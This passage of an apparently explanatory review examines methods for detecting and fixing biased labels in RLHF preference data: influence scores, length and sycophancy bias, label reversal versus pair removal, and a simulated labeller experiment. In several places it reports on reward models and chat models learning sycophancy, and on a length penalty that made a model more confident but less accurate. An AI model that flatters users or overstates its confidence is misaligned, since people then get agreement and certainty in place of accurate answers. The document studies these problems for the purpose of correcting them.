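|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. Some of the labels the method found were plainly wrong. In one case, a user locked out of a car asked whom to call, and the labeller preferred an answer about a jump-start app over a shorter one that suggested roadside assistance.

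The results still support checking the flagged labels rather than reversing them automatically. Reversing all 100 labels flagged for length would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct labels wrong. These 100 labels are also less than 1% of the training set, and the share of wrong labels is probably lower further down the ranking.

The random pairs are a weak comparison for length bias. Scores based on the Concise set tend to pick out pairs with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one. Wrong labels may be common among all such pairs, in which case a simple length filter would have found many of the same errors. A random sample of pairs with a similar difference in length would have shown whether the scores do better than such a filter. It would also have made it harder for the annotators who were authors to guess which pairs the method had flagged.

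In the sycophancy experiment, a surprisingly high 33% of random pairs had wrong labels, though many of these may be disagreements between reasonable people. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) applied a different method for tracing the effects of training data to the 8,552 test pairs of Anthropic-HH and flagged 450 of them. The number of errors found depended heavily on the judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in the test data, but when Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the pairs as well, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three on only 38. According to Gemini, the flagged pairs were wrong 31.5% of the time, about 1.7 times as often as random ones. This ratio was also 1.7 in Min and colleagues' sycophancy survey, and it was 3.6 in their length survey.

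### Wrong labels and biased labellers

Min and colleagues conclude from their survey that labeller bias is not uncommon in real data. But they counted wrong labels, and some of these may be noise. The flagged pairs can't show whether the errors follow a pattern, because the method selected them for having long or sycophantic chosen answers. The random pairs weren't selected this way, so if labellers had no length bias, the 13 wrong labels among these pairs should favour the longer answer about as often as the shorter one. Min and colleagues don't report this split, and 13 labels would be too few to tell whether labellers had a length bias.

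Some labels may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. They found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. A pattern in the labels can therefore come from how the task was presented, in which case retraining the annotators would not remove it.

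Sycophancy is a further problem because agreeing with a user is often correct. The scale that Min and colleagues used gives its lowest score to neutral answers that don't try to agree with the user, and it doesn't account for whether the user is right. One of the four pairs that their scores ranked as most helpful shows the consequence. A user asked whether they could leave vanilla extract out of a chocolate cake. The chosen answer said that vanilla was essential, while the rejected one said, more sensibly, that it was optional. In one of their examples of mislabelled pairs, a user remarked that "God bless" is still a good sentiment, and the chosen answer warmly agreed, which isn't a factual error.

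In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this distinction matters. They had a language model grade 18,060 Anthropic-HH pairs in which the user made a claim. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 14.7 for moral claims on which people reasonably disagree, but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

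They also counted inappropriate agreement, where an answer endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. In 8.8% of pairs, only the chosen answer did this, and in 6.4% only the rejected one did. So labellers preferred inappropriate agreement to an answer without it in at most a quarter of the pairs where they chose the more agreeable answer. This weakens an earlier finding, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. Labellers may often prefer such answers because the user is right. These counts also mean that a validation set that treats agreement itself as a fault will flag many good labels.

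A better validation set would contain only pairs in which the user is wrong and the chosen answer corrects the error. Judging which pairs qualify is difficult, even with detailed instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three language models as graders, and the models agreed only moderately on which answers were inappropriate. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed somewhat more in a small trial. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines an answer as sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the answer becomes worse as a result. Three annotators applied this test to 48 conversations, with pairwise agreement of 86%. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.67. They agreed least on whether the user had given a cue.

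## Does acting on the scores improve reward models or labellers?

Min and colleagues took the two training sets in which they had planted biased labels, reversed the labels with the highest influence scores, and trained new reward models on the altered sets. They tried reversing 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as many labels as they had planted.

### Retraining on reversed labels

The table gives the accuracy of the reward models in the length experiment. The last column is the average accuracy across the two sets, weighted by size, and is not in the paper.

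| Training data | Concise set | Verbose set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% of labels reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on the Concise set rose by 14 points and exceeded that of the model trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the reversals also corrected biased labels already in Anthropic-HH. But accuracy on the Verbose set fell by 7 points, and accuracy on all 6,121 pairs rose only from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

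A model is right on the Concise set when it prefers the shorter answer, and on the Verbose set when it prefers the longer one. The last repaired model therefore preferred the shorter answer in 64% of the pairs where the labeller did, and in 62% of the pairs where the labeller preferred the longer one. It had learned to favour short answers almost regardless of the labeller's choice. Across both sets, it preferred the shorter answer 63% of the time, up from 53% before the repair, while the labellers did so 43% of the time.

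These figures suggest a fault in the training or the evaluation. In the data with planted bias, the labels favoured the longer answer in roughly three-quarters of pairs, yet the model trained on it slightly preferred shorter answers. The model trained on the original labels was also at chance, whereas Wu's uncorrupted reward model was about 17 points above chance on Anthropic-HH. A simple mix-up in the table wouldn't explain this, because swapping the two columns or inverting the accuracies would still leave every total below 53%. The length results are therefore poor evidence that the repair makes a reward model better at judging answers.

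The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Here the second set contains the 150 validation pairs whose chosen answer had the higher sycophancy rating.

| Training data | Less Sycophantic set | More Sycophantic set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sycophancy bias | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 2.09% of labels reversed | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| 4.17% reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
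| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

The largest repair raised the number of correct predictions from 206 to 225 out of 321. That is seven more than with the original labels, which could easily be chance, and the totals didn't rise steadily with the number of reversals. The two sets also leave out the 750 validation pairs whose answers had equal sycophancy ratings. Those pairs would have made a good test, because a reward model can't get them right just by penalising agreement.

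Both experiments measured improvement on the same Concise and Less Sycophantic pairs that had determined which labels to reverse, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting those particular pairs. The largest length repair also reversed 1,476 labels when only 984 were planted, so at least 492 of the reversals changed labels that the experiment had not altered. Min and colleagues didn't try reversing the same number of labels by a simpler rule, such as difference in length, so we can't tell from the tables whether influence scores were needed.

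### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Correcting for length can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *Reward Bias Substitution* used a public reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning. Subtracting 8 points of reward per 100 tokens cut the model's average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. The paper attributes the change to the length penalty discouraging hedging.

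Reversing labels in favour of short answers could also teach a reward model to favour sycophancy. The same paper analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a dispute on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, the length penalty in the experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy.

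Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs can't rule out such side effects. The paper proves this by constructing four cases that share a reward model, a correction and test pairs, and differ only in the language model the developer then trains. In the first case, the correction improves the answers without side effects. In the second, it improves the answers but also shifts a second bias. In the third, it shifts the second bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it makes the answers worse. Any score calculated from the test pairs is the same in all four cases, including accuracies like those in the tables above.

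The recommended check is to train a language model briefly with the corrected reward model, or use the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and then measure the length, confidence and sycophancy of the output. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that the paper surveys includes enough of these measurements to show that the correction worked. Min and colleagues didn't train an assistant with their repaired reward models either. The TriviaQA experiment changed the reward rather than the training labels, so it is still unclear how often repairing labels has similar side effects.

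### Reversing labels or removing pairs

Reversing labels is risky because it reduces the number of wrong labels only if most of the reversed labels were wrong. Removing pairs has an easier condition to meet: it raises the share of correct labels in the remaining data as long as the removed pairs were mislabelled more often than average. Based on Min and colleagues' survey of original labels, reversing even the 100 pairs flagged for length would barely have reduced the number of wrong labels. Removing those pairs would have been easier to justify, since they were mislabelled far more often than random ones.

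*Clean First, Align Later* compares the two treatments across four preference datasets. It covers 13 cleaning methods, none of them based on influence. The main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the language model's answers.

Five ways of detecting bad pairs come in both a removal and a reversal version, which makes 20 comparisons. Removal led to the higher average score in 16 of them. Compared with no cleaning, removal raised the score in 13 cases, while reversal raised it in only three and usually lowered it. Two of those three were on Anthropic-HH, where reversing the labels that a committee of reward models disagreed with raised the score from 6.0 to about 7.

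One reason is that reversal only fixes a swapped label. When the researchers read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product information. Answers to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, so neither label is much use. Removal also gets rid of pairs in which both answers are harmful.

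The most successful method used six public reward models and removed every pair in which most of them preferred the rejected answer. It had the highest average score on all four datasets, well ahead of removal based on GPT-4o's judgement alone. But removing only the pairs in which all six models preferred the rejected answer gave worse results than using GPT-4o on three of the four datasets. The final scores also came from a reward model, which may share some of the six models' preferences.

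Majority voting among public reward models is an obvious alternative to influence scores because it needs no trusted validation set. But it can't catch a bias that most of these models share, and a preference for long answers may well be one. The benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels each method caught, since nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong.

The most direct test of removing pairs by influence was small. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons of short summaries. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs and left out the posts being summarized. They estimated influence with the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient step by step. This avoids DataInf's swap of the average and the inverse,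 but they used only 20 training pairs for each step, which makes the estimate noisy.

They measured influence on 100 validation pairs and tested accuracy on 1,000 others, which avoided the overlap in Min and colleagues' test. Removing the most harmful 10% of pairs and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%. The gain was not statistically significant, because the margin of error with 1,000 test pairs is about three points. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset.

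Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried the plain comparison of gradients that Min and colleagues had left out. Removing the pairs it ranked as most harmful worked about as well as removing random pairs, which suggests that the Hessian matters. But the two methods largely agreed about which pairs were most harmful, so the difference in their results may be noise. The plain comparison was clearly better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful left accuracy at about 56%.

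### Why the most helpful pairs may not be the best

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that pairs with mid-range scores were better to keep than those with the most helpful scores. They trained two small language models directly with DPO on 5,000 pairs and measured each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs, using the plain comparison of gradients. Their high scores mark helpful pairs, the opposite of Min and colleagues' convention.

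They split the training pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs. The least helpful third made the models worse, as expected. With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew. With the most helpful third, the margin also grew, but the test loss fell and then rose.

Loss and margin can rise together because the loss hardly changes once a chosen answer has a large lead. Suppose the lead grows from 4 to 8 on one pair and falls from 1 to −1 on another. The average lead rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the average loss rises from 0.17 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were overfitting, with larger leads on a few pairs and smaller ones on many others. They blame the validation set, which reflects the opinions of particular annotators and is an imperfect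 guide to what people prefer. Their truncated influence function therefore selects a pair $d$ only if its score lies between two cut-offs:

$$\text{TIF}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < \text{IF}(d) < \delta_{\text{large}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is another reason to be wary of reversing the labels of the pairs that Min and colleagues flag, though not a reason to keep those pairs, since the harmful end of the range was bad in both studies. Reversing the label of a very harmful pair usually makes it a very helpful one, so reversing many labels adds many pairs of the kind that led to overfitting here. This might help explain why Min and colleagues' repaired model favoured short answers so indiscriminately, though a reward model may not overfit the way a language model trained with DPO does.

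Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. The pairs they selected for different models overlapped only partly, and overlapped more within a model family than between families. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model, so an influence score mixes the label's correctness with its usefulness to one model. A developer who switches to a new base model would need to compute the scores again.

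Scoring 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues devised a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines two quantities that require no gradients. One is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. The other is how much more strongly the current model favours the chosen answer than it did before DPO. They keep the pairs with mid-range values of both quantities.

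With Llama-3.1-8B, the substitute kept 64% of the data. A language model judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before DPO. The average win rate over four test sets was 87% with the substitute's selection, 78% with all the data, and 75% with a random 64%. The substitute's selections had an overlap of 0.70–0.78 with those of the truncated influence function, only somewhat above the 0.64 expected between two random selections of that size. The gains are good evidence that the substitute is useful for choosing data, but weaker evidence that it works because of influence.

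Developers can also use influence to decide what data to add. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence aware Reward Model Refinement*, use it to choose which of a language model's own answers to relabel and train the reward model on further.

### Guiding a simulated labeller

Min and colleagues also proposed using influence scores to improve labellers. They tested this in a simulation with an expert, Alice, who can label only a few pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels many. The answers came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice and Bob see the same four ratings but weight them differently, and each prefers the answer with the higher weighted sum.

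Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, where the first is for correctness and the last is for verbosity, so she cares most about correctness and dislikes verbosity. Min and colleagues gave Bob five different sets of weights in turn, all of which reward verbosity, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. Suppose answer A is more correct than answer B by 1 point and less verbose by 2, and the other ratings are equal. Alice prefers A by 1.04 + 0.66 = 1.70, while Bob, with the weights above, prefers B by 6 − 1.1 = 4.9.

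Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs and Alice 432 validation pairs. Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated the influence of each of his pairs on the loss over Alice's. They treated his pairs with scores above the median as mistakes and the rest as correct. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's four ratings from the chosen answer's. They then used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds a boundary between two groups, to look for four weights that would separate the supposed mistakes from the rest, and these became Bob's new weights. In the example, Bob chose B, which was rated 1 point lower on correctness and 2 points higher on verbosity than the answer he rejected. If this pair counts as a mistake, it pushes his weight on correctness up and his weight on verbosity down.

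Bob had agreed with Alice on about 73% of the training pairs, and the new weights raised this by 15.8 points, to about 89%. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 when their priorities are identical, rose by 0.45 from an average of about 0.36. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which fits Wu's finding that wrong labels have little effect on accuracy. Using nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance in place of influence made Bob worse on all three measures. Fifty labels from Alice improved Bob's agreement with her almost as much as 400 did.

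The simulation makes Bob's task much easier than a real labeller's. He and Alice always agree on how correct or verbose an answer is and differ only on how much each quality matters, so he has only four numbers to learn. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and non-experts may rate the same quality differently.

A simpler way to find those four numbers is to fit them directly to Alice's labels and the ratings of the answers she compared. Min and colleagues exclude this by assuming that Bob can't see those ratings. But Bob has ratings for the answers in 8,218 pairs of his own, so he could presumably rate the answers in another 50. The experiment didn't compare influence scores with this method.

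No human labeller took part. Min and colleagues expect that real labellers would study a few of the most and least influential pairs instead of running an algorithm on all of them. They would then lose an advantage of the simulation, in which the support vector machine can average out errors over thousands of pairs. Bob and Alice disagreed on only 27% of the pairs, but the median split treated 50% as mistakes, so at least 46% of the supposed mistakes were labels that Alice would have chosen too. The most extreme scores are probably more reliable, but the survey found many correct labels even among those pairs, so a labeller who studied them would still need an expert to point out the mistakes.
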